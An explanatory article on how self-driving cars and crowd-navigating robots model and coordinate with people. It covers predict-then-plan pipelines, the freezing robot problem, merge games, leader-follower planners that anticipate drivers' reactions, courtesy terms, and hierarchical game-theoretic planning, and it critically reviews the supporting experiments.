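# How autonomous systems model and coordinate with the people around them

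## Why is a person on the road not just a moving obstacle?

Autonomous systems such as self-driving cars, delivery robots and software agents work among people, whose behavior depends partly on what the machine does. The machine needs a human model to choose its actions. A human model is whatever the machine uses to predict a person, from a one-line formula to a neural network. Some models describe a person as a player in a game, some as a partner of unknown type, and some as a learner who changes with experience. Driving is the usual example, and throughout, "the car" is the automated vehicle and "the driver" is the human in another vehicle.

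A car on a ramp sometimes has to merge into slow, dense traffic. *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019) simulates this case with vehicles 4 metres long, moving at about 5 metres a second, with gaps that could be shorter than 2 metres. Where the gaps are that short, the car can merge only if somebody on the main road slows down to make room. Human drivers manage this every day, when one edges forward and another eases off to open a gap.

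Traffic researchers reserve the word "interaction" for situations like this one. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) adopts a definition in which road users interact when at least two of them may be about to occupy the same space at the same time and that possibility influences how they behave. Two drivers on different arms of a junction with traffic lights do not usually interact in this sense, because the lights determine who moves.

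### Predict first, plan second

Most automated driving software works in stages. It detects other road users, predicts where each will go over the next few seconds, and then searches for a path that makes progress while staying clear of the predicted ones. In *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018) call this the "pipeline" approach and note that its planner treats other drivers as "unalterable moving obstacles". According to *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017), nearly every study before 2010 of robots navigating among people used the same predict-then-act approach. *INTERACT* (2026) reports that it remains the predominant design in modular driving systems. Its forecasts still leave out the car's own influence on other road users.

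This design lets engineers build and test the predictor separately from the planner, and it keeps the computation manageable. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case for methods that model one vehicle and treat everyone else as part of its environment. These methods need less computation, are simpler to train, and match what a car can observe, since it has no access to other people's intentions. The simplification loses very little when the car is keeping its lane on a quiet highway.

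The pipeline gets stuck when the car has to merge into dense traffic. The predictor forecasts that the queue will keep moving nose to tail, which is accurate as long as the car stays on the ramp. The planner finds no gap in the predicted traffic and keeps the car on the ramp, so the queue keeps moving and the forecast comes true. Collecting more data this way would not expose the mistake, because the car never starts the merge that would make a driver slow down.

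Isele (2019) concluded in *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* that accurate prediction can be insufficient when a car has to merge into a gap smaller than itself. *Driving in Dense Traffic with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues that even with perfect forecasts of everyone else, staying put may be the only collision-free solution.

A car that learns by trial and error can also end up not moving. Bouton and colleagues gave their simulated car a reward of 1 for getting 50 metres past the merge point and a penalty of 1 for a collision. When they trained it directly in dense traffic, it learned to sit still in the merge lane, which avoided every collision but never completed the merge. They got round this by starting the training in sparser traffic, where the car could learn that merging was possible.

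### The freezing robot

In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described the "freezing robot" problem, which arises when a mobile robot tries to cross a crowd of pedestrians. Past a certain level of complexity, the planner judges every forward path unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive manoeuvres, although a feasible path typically exists. Trautman and Krause argued that the precision of the forecasts for each pedestrian had little to do with the problem. Other researchers had mostly blamed uncertainty, because a forecast of one pedestrian spreads out with time, and a few seconds ahead the possible positions of twenty pedestrians can cover the whole floor. On that explanation, the natural remedy was a more precise forecast for each person.

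*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) argues that a robot that treats people as moving obstacles can fail to find an acceptable path even if it knows exactly where everyone will walk. Such a robot picks the path with the lowest total of length and collision penalties. As more people share the same floor, their paths use up free space and that lowest total rises, until no path is acceptable. Uncertainty makes this worse because the robot must allow for each person being anywhere in a larger area. The problem can also arise without a large crowd. A few people walking shoulder to shoulder through an otherwise empty hall will send the robot all the way around them, even if they would gladly have let it through.

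In this argument, "perfect prediction" means knowing exactly where pedestrians will walk, assuming their paths stay the same whatever the robot does. Where real pedestrians walk depends on where the robot goes, so nobody could forecast their paths perfectly before the robot had chosen its own.

Trautman and Krause proposed to model what people in crowds do for each other, which they called joint collision avoidance. Their method starts with a separate forecast for each person and for the robot, in the form of a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth curves. It then multiplies these forecasts together with a factor that makes near-collisions improbable. For two individuals at distance d at a given moment, the factor is

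1 − α · exp(−d² / 2h²)

where h sets the safety margin and α, between 0.9 and 0.99, sets the strength of the repulsion. For two individuals far apart the factor is close to 1 and changes nothing. At zero distance it falls to between 0.01 and 0.1. The planner looks for the most probable combination of everybody's paths, the robot's included. The robot takes the first step of its own path, observes the crowd again, and the planner repeats the calculation. In effect the robot enters the forecast as one more pedestrian, and the predicted paths of the others bend around it as its path bends around them. If somebody fails to make room, the observations come to outweigh the assumption of cooperation and the robot goes round.

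A first test used video of pedestrians outside a university building in Zurich. The planner received the start and destination of a real person who had crossed the crowd. Over the ten runs that Trautman tabulates, the average path length was 378 pixels for the real pedestrians, 370 for the interacting planner, and 403 for a planner that assumed no cooperation. The noncooperative planner's detours did not make it reliably safe. In one run it came within 8 pixels of somebody, less than the width of a person's shoulders, which is roughly 13 pixels. But the people in the video had already opened a gap for the pedestrian whose place the planner took, so the test could show that the planner predicted the gap, but not that anyone would open one for a machine.

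In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues sent a wheeled robot back and forth through a Caltech cafeteria at lunchtime, between points 6 metres apart in a straight line. Patrons had no script, though signs at the door warned them about the robot and the filming. People barely noticed an early version because it was so slight, so the team built it out to the size of a human torso and gave it a tablet for a face and a sun hat. Overhead cameras tracked the crowd and gave the planner data on only the five people most likely to collide with the robot. In about three months, the team attempted about 800 runs and collected 488.

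The experiment compared five ways of steering the robot. The noncooperative planner forecast each person's path separately, using a detailed model of where cafeteria patrons tend to go next, and then planned around the forecasts. A basic interacting planner had the cooperation factor but not the detailed model of destinations, and a fuller version had both. A reactive planner drove straight towards the goal and slowed or stopped whenever a collision looked likely. In the fifth method, human operators steered the robot by remote control. A run counted as unsafe when the robot came within a metre of someone, neither was making progress towards avoiding the other, and the operator had to hit the emergency stop.

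| Planner | Runs | Unsafe runs | Unsafe, adjusted for crowd density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noncooperative | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Interacting, basic | 89 | 28% | about 42% |
| Interacting, with destinations | 108 | 19% | about 32% |

The last column adjusts for crowd density. Trautman and colleagues report that the noncooperative planner was unsafe more than three times as often as the fuller interacting one, but their counts show that the interacting planners happened to do more of their runs in thin crowds, where navigation is easier. The adjusted figures weight each planner's failure rate at each density by the share of the noncooperative planner's runs at that density. This reduces the fuller planner's advantage to a factor of about two, and even that is a rough estimate because the fuller planner made only five runs in the two densest bands.

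The planners rank in the same order after the adjustment. The middle row matters most because the basic interacting planner did better than the noncooperative one despite having a worse model of individual people. Accounting for the way people make room helped more than predicting where each person was heading.

The noncooperative planner computed its paths as if nobody could see the robot. It found no way through the middle and sent the robot creeping along the walls, where its steering was too imprecise to avoid collisions. The reactive planner was always safe, by design, but in crowds denser than 0.55 people per square metre it stopped moving forward and waited for the room to thin out. Above about 0.8 people per square metre, with patrons nearly shoulder to shoulder, every autonomous planner except the reactive one was consistently unsafe.

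People also behaved differently when the robot stood still. *The way of the Droid is near* (Zobel, 2011), a Caltech account of the experiments, reports that passers-by generally ignored the robot while it moved with purpose. Once it paused, some began to harass it, and a crowd could gather and keep it from setting off again. A planner that treats stopping as the safe default doesn't account for these reactions.

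The mechanism applies to cars on a highway better than the numbers from the cafeteria do. The robot was slow (the reactive planner's top speed was 0.3 metres a second), and an operator stood a few metres away, which probably affected the crowd.

One fix is to make the forecast depend on the car's plan, so that the predicted drivers react to it. The pipeline gives people all the priority, and this change can shift all of it to the car. Trautman warns that a robot that expects everyone to give way would be overaggressive and potentially dangerous. Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, see the same tendency in driving planners that condition their predictions on the car's path, because these planners implicitly expect others to yield. Researchers use game theory to reason about behavior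 between these two extremes.

### The merge as a game

A game, in this sense, is a situation in which two or more players each choose an action and each player's result depends on all the choices. A payoff is a number that scores a result for one player. When an agent collects scores over many steps, the rule that assigns them is called a reward function.

In a simplified merge, the car and one driver approach the same spot, and each chooses once whether to go or yield. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, with the car's listed first.

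| | Driver goes | Driver yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Car goes** | −10, −10 | 3, 1 |
| **Car yields** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

If both go, they crash, and if both yield, neither moves. If one goes and the other yields, both get where they are heading, and the one that goes first does a little better.

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If the driver goes, the car's best response is to yield, since 1 is better than −10. If the driver yields, the car's best response is to go, since 3 is better than 0. The same holds for the driver. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. The merge game has two pure equilibria, meaning equilibria in which each player chooses a definite action. Either the car goes and the driver yields, or the driver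 goes and the car yields.

In the third equilibrium, both choose at random. If the driver goes with probability q, the car's expected payoff is −10q + 3(1 − q), or 3 − 13q, for going and q for yielding. The two are equal when q = 3/14, about 21%. The game is symmetric, so the car must also go with probability 3/14 to leave the driver indifferent. This mixed equilibrium is a poor outcome for both. They crash with probability (3/14)², about 4.6%, and both yield about 62% of the time. Each expects a payoff of 0.21, well short of the 1 that even the yielding player gets in a pure equilibrium. Making the crash worse mostly increases the waiting. If the crash payoff is −1,000 instead of −10, both sides yield more than 99% of the time.

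The equilibria do not determine which of the two orderly outcomes will happen. People settle that with a convention, such as "main road first" or "take turns", which works only if both sides use the same one. If the car is on the side road and follows the first convention while the driver on the main road waits for it to take its turn, both yield. If the driver follows the first and the car takes its turn, both go. The law supplies only some of these conventions. Wang and colleagues give the example of a lane change in congested traffic, where the rules forbid a collision but do not specify how drivers should cooperate or compete to create the gap, so social norms usually govern how they do it.

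The game also shows what is wrong with the pipeline. A predictor that ignores the car's influence gives a single probability q that the driver goes, whatever the car is about to do. With these payoffs, the car does better by going than by yielding only if q is below 3/14. Drivers on a main road nearly always keep going when nobody pushes in, so a predictor trained on ordinary traffic will put q close to 1 and the car will yield every time. To decide whether to go, the car needs the probability that the driver will go if the car goes.

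### Committing first

If the car can move first, visibly and irrevocably, say by putting its nose far enough over the line that the driver must react, the merge becomes a leader-follower (Stackelberg) game, in which one side commits and the other responds. If the car goes, the driver gets −10 by going and 1 by yielding, so the driver yields. If the car yields, the driver goes. The car therefore gets 3 by going and 1 by yielding, so it goes, and the result is the equilibrium it prefers.

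The driver could commit too, and if both do, they crash. Commitment also works only if the other side sees it. Fisac and colleagues point out that treating the human purely as a follower assumes the driver can observe or exactly predict the car's planned path, which is hardly realistic beyond a very short time ahead. The car's 3 points also depend on the driver never making a mistake.

### Drivers who choose imperfectly

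The most common way to drop that last assumption is to model people as noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational. Such a person picks better actions more often, but not always. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × reward), so for two actions A and B

P(A) = exp(β × reward of A) / [exp(β × reward of A) + exp(β × reward of B)]

The number β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 both actions are equally likely, and as β grows, the person's choice approaches the best response. Fisac and colleagues use a rule of this kind to model the driver in their planner, but with the total reward expected over the next few seconds instead of a one-off payoff.

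When the car commits first in the merge game and goes, the driver gets −10 for going and 1 for yielding. The difference is 11, so the formula gives the driver a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(11β)) of going anyway. If the car yields, the driver goes with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−3β)).

| β | Driver fails to yield to a committed car | Car's expected payoff if it goes | Car's expected payoff if it yields |
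|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 10% | 1.70 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | about 25% | −0.25 | 0.57 |

At β = 0.2 the car should go, and at β = 0.1 it should yield. The decision switches at a β of about 0.135, where the driver fails to yield a little over 18% of the time. The road, the payoffs and the car are the same in both rows, so the different decisions come entirely from the car's model of the driver. If the car uses β = 0.2 for a driver whose true β is 0.1, it will go and, on average, do worse than if it had yielded.

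The noisy rationality model assumes that people make fewer errors as the stakes rise. If β stays at 0.1 but the crash becomes ten times worse, at −100 for both, the driver fails to yield only about 4 times in 100,000. The car's expected payoff for going rises to nearly 3, so the car should now go, whereas before it should have yielded. This prediction may be fair for a driver who is watching the car, but it is badly wrong for one who is looking at a phone, because the severity of a crash doesn't make the driver more likely to see the car.

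### Why driving is a mixed-motive game

Game theorists sort games by how far the players' interests agree. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one side's gain is the other's loss. In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same reward, so the only difficulty is coordination. Two people who meet head-on in a corridor are close to this case, because neither cares which side they pass on, but they can still sidestep into each other several times. Most dealings between people are mixed-motive, with some interests shared and some opposed.

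Either extreme would be a dangerous way for the car to model the driver. Suppose the car commits first and treats the driver as a zero-sum opponent who wants whatever is worst for the car. It would then predict that the driver will ram it if it goes and sit still if it yields, just to hold it up. Its best choice is to yield and wait, so it freezes again. If the car instead assumes a common payoff, the driver's objective is identical to its own. It would then predict that the driver will always let it in, so it would go every time.

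In a real merge, the two players' interests partly align and partly conflict. Their payoffs add up to 4 when only one goes, 0 when both wait and −20 when they crash, so both want somebody to go and neither wants a collision. They disagree only about who goes first, which is worth 2 points to each of them. A driver who would like to be in front therefore still has a reason to let the car in once it has clearly started to move.

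## How can a car plan around a driver who will react to it?

*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes a planner that makes use of a driver's reasons to give way. It predicts how the driver would respond to each path the car might take, then picks the path that works out best for the car given that response. Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), describes the method in detail, and an extended paper followed in 2018. Later planners have kept much of the method's structure.

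### Plan, predict, act once, replan

In a full game, the car and the driver would each reason about the other without knowing the other's reward function. Sadigh gives three reasons for not solving that game: the computation is prohibitive, people don't solve games in everyday tasks, and when a game has several equilibria, it is unclear which one to expect. The planner therefore treats the encounter as a leader-follower game, with the car as leader.

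The planner starts with a candidate plan for the car, a sequence of steering and acceleration commands covering a short horizon. It works out which sequence of the driver's own commands would give the driver the highest reward if the car carried out that plan. It then scores the two sequences together using the car's reward function and adjusts the candidate until the score stops improving. The car carries out only the first command, and the planner repeats the calculation at the next time step with the new positions and speeds. Control engineers call this model predictive control.

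With x for the current positions and speeds, a for the car's plan and h for the driver's, the calculation has two layers:

h\*(a) = the h that maximises R_driver(x, a, h)

a\* = the a that maximises R_car(x, a, h\*(a))

The pipeline design uses a fixed forecast in place of h\*(a). Sadigh compares the pair of vehicles to an underactuated system, a machine whose controls can move some parts only indirectly. The car controls its own motion directly but can influence the other vehicle only through its driver's responses.

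### Learning the driver's reward

The planner needs the driver's reward function to predict a best response, and no sensor can measure that. Sadigh estimated it with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from the person's behavior. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features. Engineers choose the features by hand, and recorded driving determines the weights. Sadigh used five features:

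- distance from the edges of the road
- distance from the middle of the lane
- the squared difference between the driver's speed and the speed limit
- the direction of the driver's vehicle relative to the road
- closeness to the car, with a bell-shaped penalty that reaches further along the car's direction of travel than to its sides

The link between weights and behavior is the noisily rational model. Given a set of weights, the probability that the driver produces a particular sequence of commands h is

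P(h) = exp(R_driver(h)) / ∫ exp(R_driver(h′)) dh′

This formula extends the two-action formula from the merge game to every sequence the driver could have produced. It needs no separate β, because multiplying all the weights by the same number has the same effect as changing β. The algorithm searches for the weights that make the recorded driving most probable.

The integral covers every possible sequence of commands, so computing it directly is impractical. The algorithm instead assumes that each recorded path was locally optimal, meaning that no small change would have increased its reward. It then approximates the reward near that path with a quadratic function, for which the integral has an exact formula.

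All the recordings came from one person, who drove in a simulator among automated cars that followed precomputed routes and never reacted to anything. The recordings could therefore show how this driver avoids other vehicles, but they included no examples of the driver negotiating with a car that might give way.

The planner also prepares only for the driver's most probable response, even though the weights are learned using a model in which people choose noisily. Sadigh lists probabilistic prediction among the improvements needed before the method could be used on the road.

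### How far the driver gives way

To improve its candidate plan, the planner needs to know how the driver's response shifts when the car's plan shifts slightly. The answer follows from the driver's reward function. In the simplest case, the car chooses a single number a and the driver a single number h. At the driver's best response the reward is at a peak, so its slope in h is zero:

∂R_driver/∂h = 0 at h = h\*(a)

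This holds whatever the car does. If a changes, h\* has to change by just enough to keep the slope at zero. Differentiating both sides with respect to a gives

(∂²R_driver/∂h²) · (dh\*/da) + ∂²R_driver/∂h∂a = 0

and therefore

dh\*/da = −(∂²R_driver/∂h²)⁻¹ · (∂²R_driver/∂h∂a)

The second derivative measures how sharply the driver's reward falls away from its peak. The cross-derivative measures how much the car's action changes the driver's incentive to increase or decrease h. The driver will change h only a little if they have strong preferences about it, but more if their incentives depend heavily on the car. When the plans contain many commands, the derivatives become matrices and the same formula applies.

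Suppose a driver prefers to travel at 30 metres a second but also wants to match the speed s of the car ahead. If the driver's speed is v, the reward is

R_driver = −(v − 30)² − (v − s)²

Setting the slope in v to zero gives v = (30 + s)/2. The formula for the response gives the same result, since the second derivative is −4 and the cross-derivative is 2, so v changes with s at a rate of −(−4)⁻¹ × 2 = 1/2. The driver slows by half as much as the car. If the car drops from 30 to 20, the driver drops from 30 to 25.

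The slope of one-half depends on the weights. If matching the car's speed mattered four times as much to the driver as travelling at 30, the slope would be 4/5 and the driver would drop to 22. If it mattered a quarter as much, the slope would be 1/5 and the driver would drop only to 28. A car that has learned the wrong weights will expect too much or too little braking.

The slope enters the car's plan through the chain rule. The effect of a small change in the car's plan on the car's reward is

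dR_car/da = ∂R_car/∂a + (∂R_car/∂h) · (dh\*/da)

A planner with a fixed forecast would use only the first term. The second adds what the car gains or loses through the driver's reaction. Suppose the car's reward is −(s − 30)² − v², so the car does best when it travels at 30 and the driver goes slowly. With a fixed forecast of v, the car's best speed is 30. With the driver's response included, its best speed is 18, which slows the driver to 24. The car gives up some of its own speed because it can slow the driver only by slowing down itself.

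This calculation covers only small adjustments around one response, so it misses a driver who switches from braking behind the car to accelerating past it. The planner's search is also local, so it can settle on a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best overall.

### Merging in front, blocking lanes and backing up

On a poster about the planner, Sadigh and colleagues contrast two ways of changing lanes. A car that treats the human driver as a moving obstacle merges behind them, while one that predicts the driver's response merges in front and relies on them to brake. The extended paper, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), reports that the car was more efficient when it predicted the driver's response than when it treated the driver as an obstacle.

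The planner also produced manoeuvres that look like deliberate communication. The car sat across two lanes so that a driver behind it would move into a third, and at a four-way stop it backed up slightly, which led the driver to go first. Nobody had programmed these moves, and the planner has no concept of a signal. The reversing fits the driver's learned reward, because crossing is less risky for the driver when the car is further from the junction.

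In the tests with people, however, the researchers did program the goals. In the control condition, the car's reward resembled the one learned from the human driver, with terms for avoiding collisions and keeping up speed. In the experimental condition, they added a term that rewarded a particular effect on the driver, and the planner computed how to produce it. The term for slowing the driver down was minus the square of the driver's speed, as in the example above.

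| Situation | Effect added to the car's reward | What the car did | How participants responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, neighboring lanes | Driver slows down | Merged in front | Drove more slowly |
| Highway, car ahead in the same lane | Driver moves left, or right | Blocked two lanes | Moved to the intended side |
| Four-way stop | Driver crosses first | Backed up slightly | Crossed first more often |

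Sadigh recruited ten people, eight men and two women, all with at least two years' driving experience. They drove with a steering wheel and pedals in a simple simulator that showed the road from above. The responses in the table are differences from the control condition, and all were statistically significant (p < 0.001). The participants' speeds and paths shifted in the predicted direction but did not match those of a simulated driver who followed the model exactly.

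The small p-values are less impressive than they look, because the analysis of speed has 160 degrees of freedom in its error term but only ten participants, so each person must have been measured many times. The results are good evidence that the car could influence these ten people in these three situations. They are much weaker evidence of how a wider range of drivers would respond, particularly on a real road, where being cut off is frightening and a crash causes injuries.

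### A driver who already knows the plan

The method relies on the strong assumption that the driver knows the car's plan. Sadigh begins with a plausible model in which the driver predicts what the car will do from what it has done so far, and responds to that prediction. The planner then replaces the prediction with the car's actual plan. Sadigh justifies this by the short planning horizon, over which a driver should be able to guess what the car will do.

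As a result, the predicted driver can react to things that have not happened yet. Suppose the car plans to hold its lane for half a second and then move over. In the calculation, the driver may start braking during that half-second, before a real driver would have seen anything unusual. This prediction is open to Fisac and colleagues' objection that drivers cannot foresee a car's path for long.

The predicted driver also takes the car's plan as settled and chooses the best response to it, and never speeds up to discourage the car from merging. Sadigh concedes that this model "would certainly not work well in adversarial scenarios" but argues that it is good enough for everyday driving.

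Replanning corrects only part of the error. If the driver fails to brake, the next calculation starts from the true, smaller gap, but the same model still predicts that the driver is about to brake. A car that keeps relying on this prediction could crash. In later experiments where the car probed drivers to learn their type, Sadigh found that the car's reward function sometimes led it dangerously close to the other vehicle and even into collisions.

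### Courtesy

When a driver reliably gives way, the car benefits from pushing in. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sadigh, 2020) describes this behavior as "more assertive, more efficient, and in many settings safer". *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) criticizes it. Selfish objectives had not mattered when cars timidly kept out of the way, but cars that could predict people's reactions were starting to cut them off. Anca Dragan co-authored both this critique and the 2016 planner.

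Sun and colleagues kept the leader-follower calculation and changed what the car optimises. They work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed:

car's total cost = car's own cost + λ × inconvenience to the driver

inconvenience = max(0, driver's cost given the car's plan − driver's cost in a comparison case)

The number λ sets how much the driver's inconvenience counts. Penalizing the car for all of the driver's inconvenience, including delays the car didn't cause, would have been simpler but might have made the car too cautious. Because of the maximum with zero, the car gets no credit for making the driver better off than in the comparison case. Sun and colleagues base this on prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which losses weigh more heavily than gains.

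In the earlier example, the car slowed to 18 metres a second to bring the driver down to 24. Without the car, the driver would travel at 30 with no inconvenience. If the car is penalized for the driver's inconvenience with λ = 5, its best speed rises to 26 and the driver's speed rises to 28. The car still slows the driver a little because doing so increases its own reward.

How a courteous car behaves depends on the case against which its inconvenience to the other driver is measured. Sun and colleagues tried three cases, in which the car is absent, is there only to help the driver, or carries on doing what it was doing before. They simulated a driver turning right into the path of the car, which was coming from the left. Under either of the first two comparisons, the courteous car slowed down and let the driver go first. Under the third, it drove through without causing extra inconvenience,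 because the driver would have had to wait anyway. The definition of courtesy therefore includes a judgment about who was entitled to go.

In other simulations, a courteous car changing lanes left a larger gap so that the driver behind braked less. When that driver was going slightly faster, the car merged behind instead. A selfish car turning left across the driver's path went at once and forced the driver to brake, while a courteous one waited in the junction. In one case, the car had to use the oncoming lane to pass an obstruction, with a third vehicle following behind. With a high enough λ, the car first reversed to keep that vehicle out of the oncoming driver's way, because it was courteous only to the oncoming driver. Sun and colleagues admit that this may not be practical on real roads.

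They also tested whether courtesy helps explain how people drive. They took 153 lane changes to the left from recordings of Interstate 80 near Emeryville, California. They ran inverse reinforcement learning twice on 100 of these, once with selfish features such as speed, comfort and distance from other vehicles, and once with the courtesy term added. They then used both learned cost functions to plan the remaining 53 lane changes. The paths planned with courtesy were closer to the human drivers' paths and left more room for the driver behind.

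An extra feature nearly always improves the fit to the data used for learning, so the result on the 53 unseen lane changes is the one that matters. It supports the idea that drivers take account of those behind them, but adding the courtesy term also changed the other weights in the cost function. Relative to the weight on reaching the new lane, the weight on avoiding jerky acceleration rose more than a hundredfold, and the weight on speed fell by about as much. Those changes may explain some of the gentler merging. Drivers may also leave room to avoid being hit from behind rather than out of courtesy, and the recordings would look much the same.

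Even if people drive courteously, designers can't determine from the recordings how courteous a car should be. Sun and colleagues note that λ, the weight on courtesy, is hard to set, and that designers may not want the car to imitate human drivers. They suggest that a car with no passengers could be more courteous than a person. Their method also relies on the driver's learned cost function, so an error in that function's weights distorts both the predicted response and the estimate of how much the driver minds the car's behavior.

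### What later planners kept

The leader-follower structure is still in use, and Lin and Tian (2025), in *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, survey its use in highway driving, merging, roundabouts and racing. Wang and colleagues point out that it assumes the driver chooses optimally while taking the car's plan as fixed, and that the car can work out the driver's cost function. *Efficient Game-Theoretic Planning with Prediction Heuristic for Socially-Compliant Autonomous Driving* (2022) justifies the leader and follower roles by arguing that one vehicle usually has the right of way. Its planner searches a tree of possible moves and scores them with separate terms for egoism and courtesy.

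Fisac and colleagues loosened the assumptions by letting the driver respond at each time step to the car's current action instead of its whole plan. They also added an estimate of how the encounter will turn out beyond the short planning horizon, so that the car can weigh the longer-term results of a move.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Predictive Control Framework with Statistical Collision Avoidance Constraints*, apply the method to overtaking. The car still acts as the leader, but it no longer treats the driver's best response as certain. The researchers tuned the predicted response to the most common reactions in a large set of recordings from German highways, rather than to one person in a simulator. One controller steers the car and predicts how the driver will change speed. Another sets the car's own speed and uses the spread of reactions in the recordings to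 limit the probability of getting too close. In simulations with both polite and aggressive drivers, overtaking was safer and more efficient than with existing methods.

Some planners explicitly aim to influence other drivers. In the simulations of *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), the car finds out whether a driver wants to go fast, then slows down in front of that driver beside the widest gap in the next lane. The driver changes lanes to get past. The car uses the same blocking manoeuvre as in 2016, but now to move the driver somewhere the designers consider better for the driver.

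Other papers also model courtesy, with different measures of what the car imposes on others. *Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (2021) adds a courtesy factor for the driver following the car. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) counts risk from other road users' points of view as well as the car's. Its example is a car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot. The manoeuvre can look safe from the car's side because its sensors keep the other vehicle in view throughout, but the other driver may not know the car is there.

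*Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (2026) extends the idea from single manoeuvres to route choice. It penalises each car for the travel time it adds to everyone else's journey, calculated by rerunning the traffic simulation without that car. Sun and colleagues make the same comparison for one driver, whereas the routing version adds up the effects on all other vehicles. The routing penalty can also be negative, so a car is rewarded if its presence shortens other people's journeys.

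## Who goes first when both the car and the driver are planning?

A leader-follower planner lets the car commit to a whole plan and assumes the driver already knows it. Game theorists use the term "information structure" for such assumptions about the order in which the players move and what each knows when choosing. Changing the information structure can reverse the car's decision even if the road, the vehicles and both reward functions stay the same.

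Suppose the car wants to move into the gap ahead of a driver in the next lane. During the next half-second the driver can leave the gap open or close it, and half a second later the car can move in or stay out. As in the merge game, whoever ends up in front gets 3 and the other gets 1, both get −10 if they collide, and both get 0 if the driver leaves the gap open but the car stays out.

If the driver believes the car will move in regardless, the best response is to leave the gap open, since 1 is better than −10. If the driver knows that the car will look again before it moves, closing the gap is better. The car will then stay out, since 1 is better than −10 for the car too, and the driver gets 3. The plan to move in regardless was therefore an empty threat, and a planner that relied on it would be assuming a gap that the driver had good reason to close.

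| Assumption about the driver | What the planner does | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the car | Forecasts the driver's path, then plans around it | Waits for a gap that opens only if the car moves |
| Accommodates the car's whole plan | Finds the driver's best response to each complete plan | Relies on the driver to make room early |
| Responds moment by moment | Solves the encounter step by step, with both sides seeing the current positions | Simplifies the vehicles or the road to keep the computation manageable |

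### A coarse game at the end of a detailed plan

Fisac and colleagues built a planner on the moment-by-moment assumption. Fully describing two vehicles takes eight numbers at each instant, and an exact solution requires computing a value for every combination of them. If each number had 20 possible settings, there would be about 26 billion combinations. The planner therefore works at two levels. The strategic level solves a game over the next 5 seconds using a rough model of the vehicles, and the tactical level plans detailed steering and acceleration for the next half-second.

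The simpler version of the strategic game tracks only three numbers: the distance between the vehicles along the road, the difference in their speeds, and the car's position across the road. That gives about 74,000 situations. A fuller version also tracks the driver's position across the road, so that the driver can change lanes too. This raises the total to about 227,000.

The algorithm solves the game backwards in ten steps of half a second:

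1. It gives every situation at the end of the 5 seconds a value of zero.
2. It moves back one step. For each situation and each action the car could take, it scores every possible action by the driver, adding the driver's immediate reward to the value of the situation that would follow.
3. It turns those scores into probabilities with the noisily rational formula.
4. It averages the car's own score over these probabilities, picks the car's best action, and stores the resulting values for the car and the driver.
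5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it reaches the present.

The car still moves first within each half-second, so this is also a leader-follower game, but the car commits to only one action at a time and chooses again after seeing what the driver did.

The car never carries out the actions found in the coarse game. The tactical planner uses only the stored values. It scores a candidate plan of five steps, each a tenth of a second long, as

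score = reward during the half-second + strategic value of the situation at the end

Fisac and colleagues computed the strategic values in advance, so the car only has to look them up.

The planner was tested on a simulated two-lane highway where both vehicles preferred the left lane. The car's reward also favored being ahead of the driver and going slightly faster.

| Situation | Tactical planner alone | With the strategic game |
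|---|---|---|
| Easy merge: car starts ahead, in the right lane | Merged slowly in front | Merged quickly in front |
| Hard merge: car starts behind, in the right lane | Overtook but stayed in the right lane | Overtook and merged in front |
| Overtaking: car starts behind, in the same lane | Accelerated, then braked and stayed behind | Overtook |

In the overtaking case, the car using the simpler strategic game moved into the right lane, sped up to almost 40 metres a second (about 5 above its target speed), and returned to the left lane. With the fuller game, the car first drove up close behind the driver to press them to move over, and went around only if they didn't. Fisac and colleagues call the close following "tailgating", and point out that solving the game does not by itself make a car more aggressive, because its behavior depends on the reward its designers choose.

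The driver in all of these tests was a simulation that planned over a short horizon and accurately predicted the car's path for the next half-second. The tactical planner assumes a similar driver, so the results show how the planner performs when its model of the driver is roughly right.

To check whether the strategic game helped only because it looked further ahead, Fisac and colleagues extended the tactical planner's horizon to 2 seconds and started its search from three different steering patterns. The planner became too slow to run in real time, and the car still failed to overtake, even when the simulated driver was given its plan. Behind a driver who held a steady 24 metres a second, the car had to brake abruptly because the planner had predicted at every step that the driver would accelerate out of its way.

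The braking is good evidence that the planner had the wrong information structure. The failure to overtake is weaker evidence, because even the longer horizon of 2 seconds is much shorter than 5 seconds. A typical lane change takes about 1.5 seconds, so an overtake, which needs two, does not fit within the longer horizon either.

The response-slope term estimates how the driver will adjust to small changes in the car's plan. Fisac and colleagues had left it out of the tactical planner. When they put it back, the car tried to move left in the hard merge before it had passed the driver, and the two collided with both versions of the strategic game. In some other situations the term made no difference, and it took a lot of computation.

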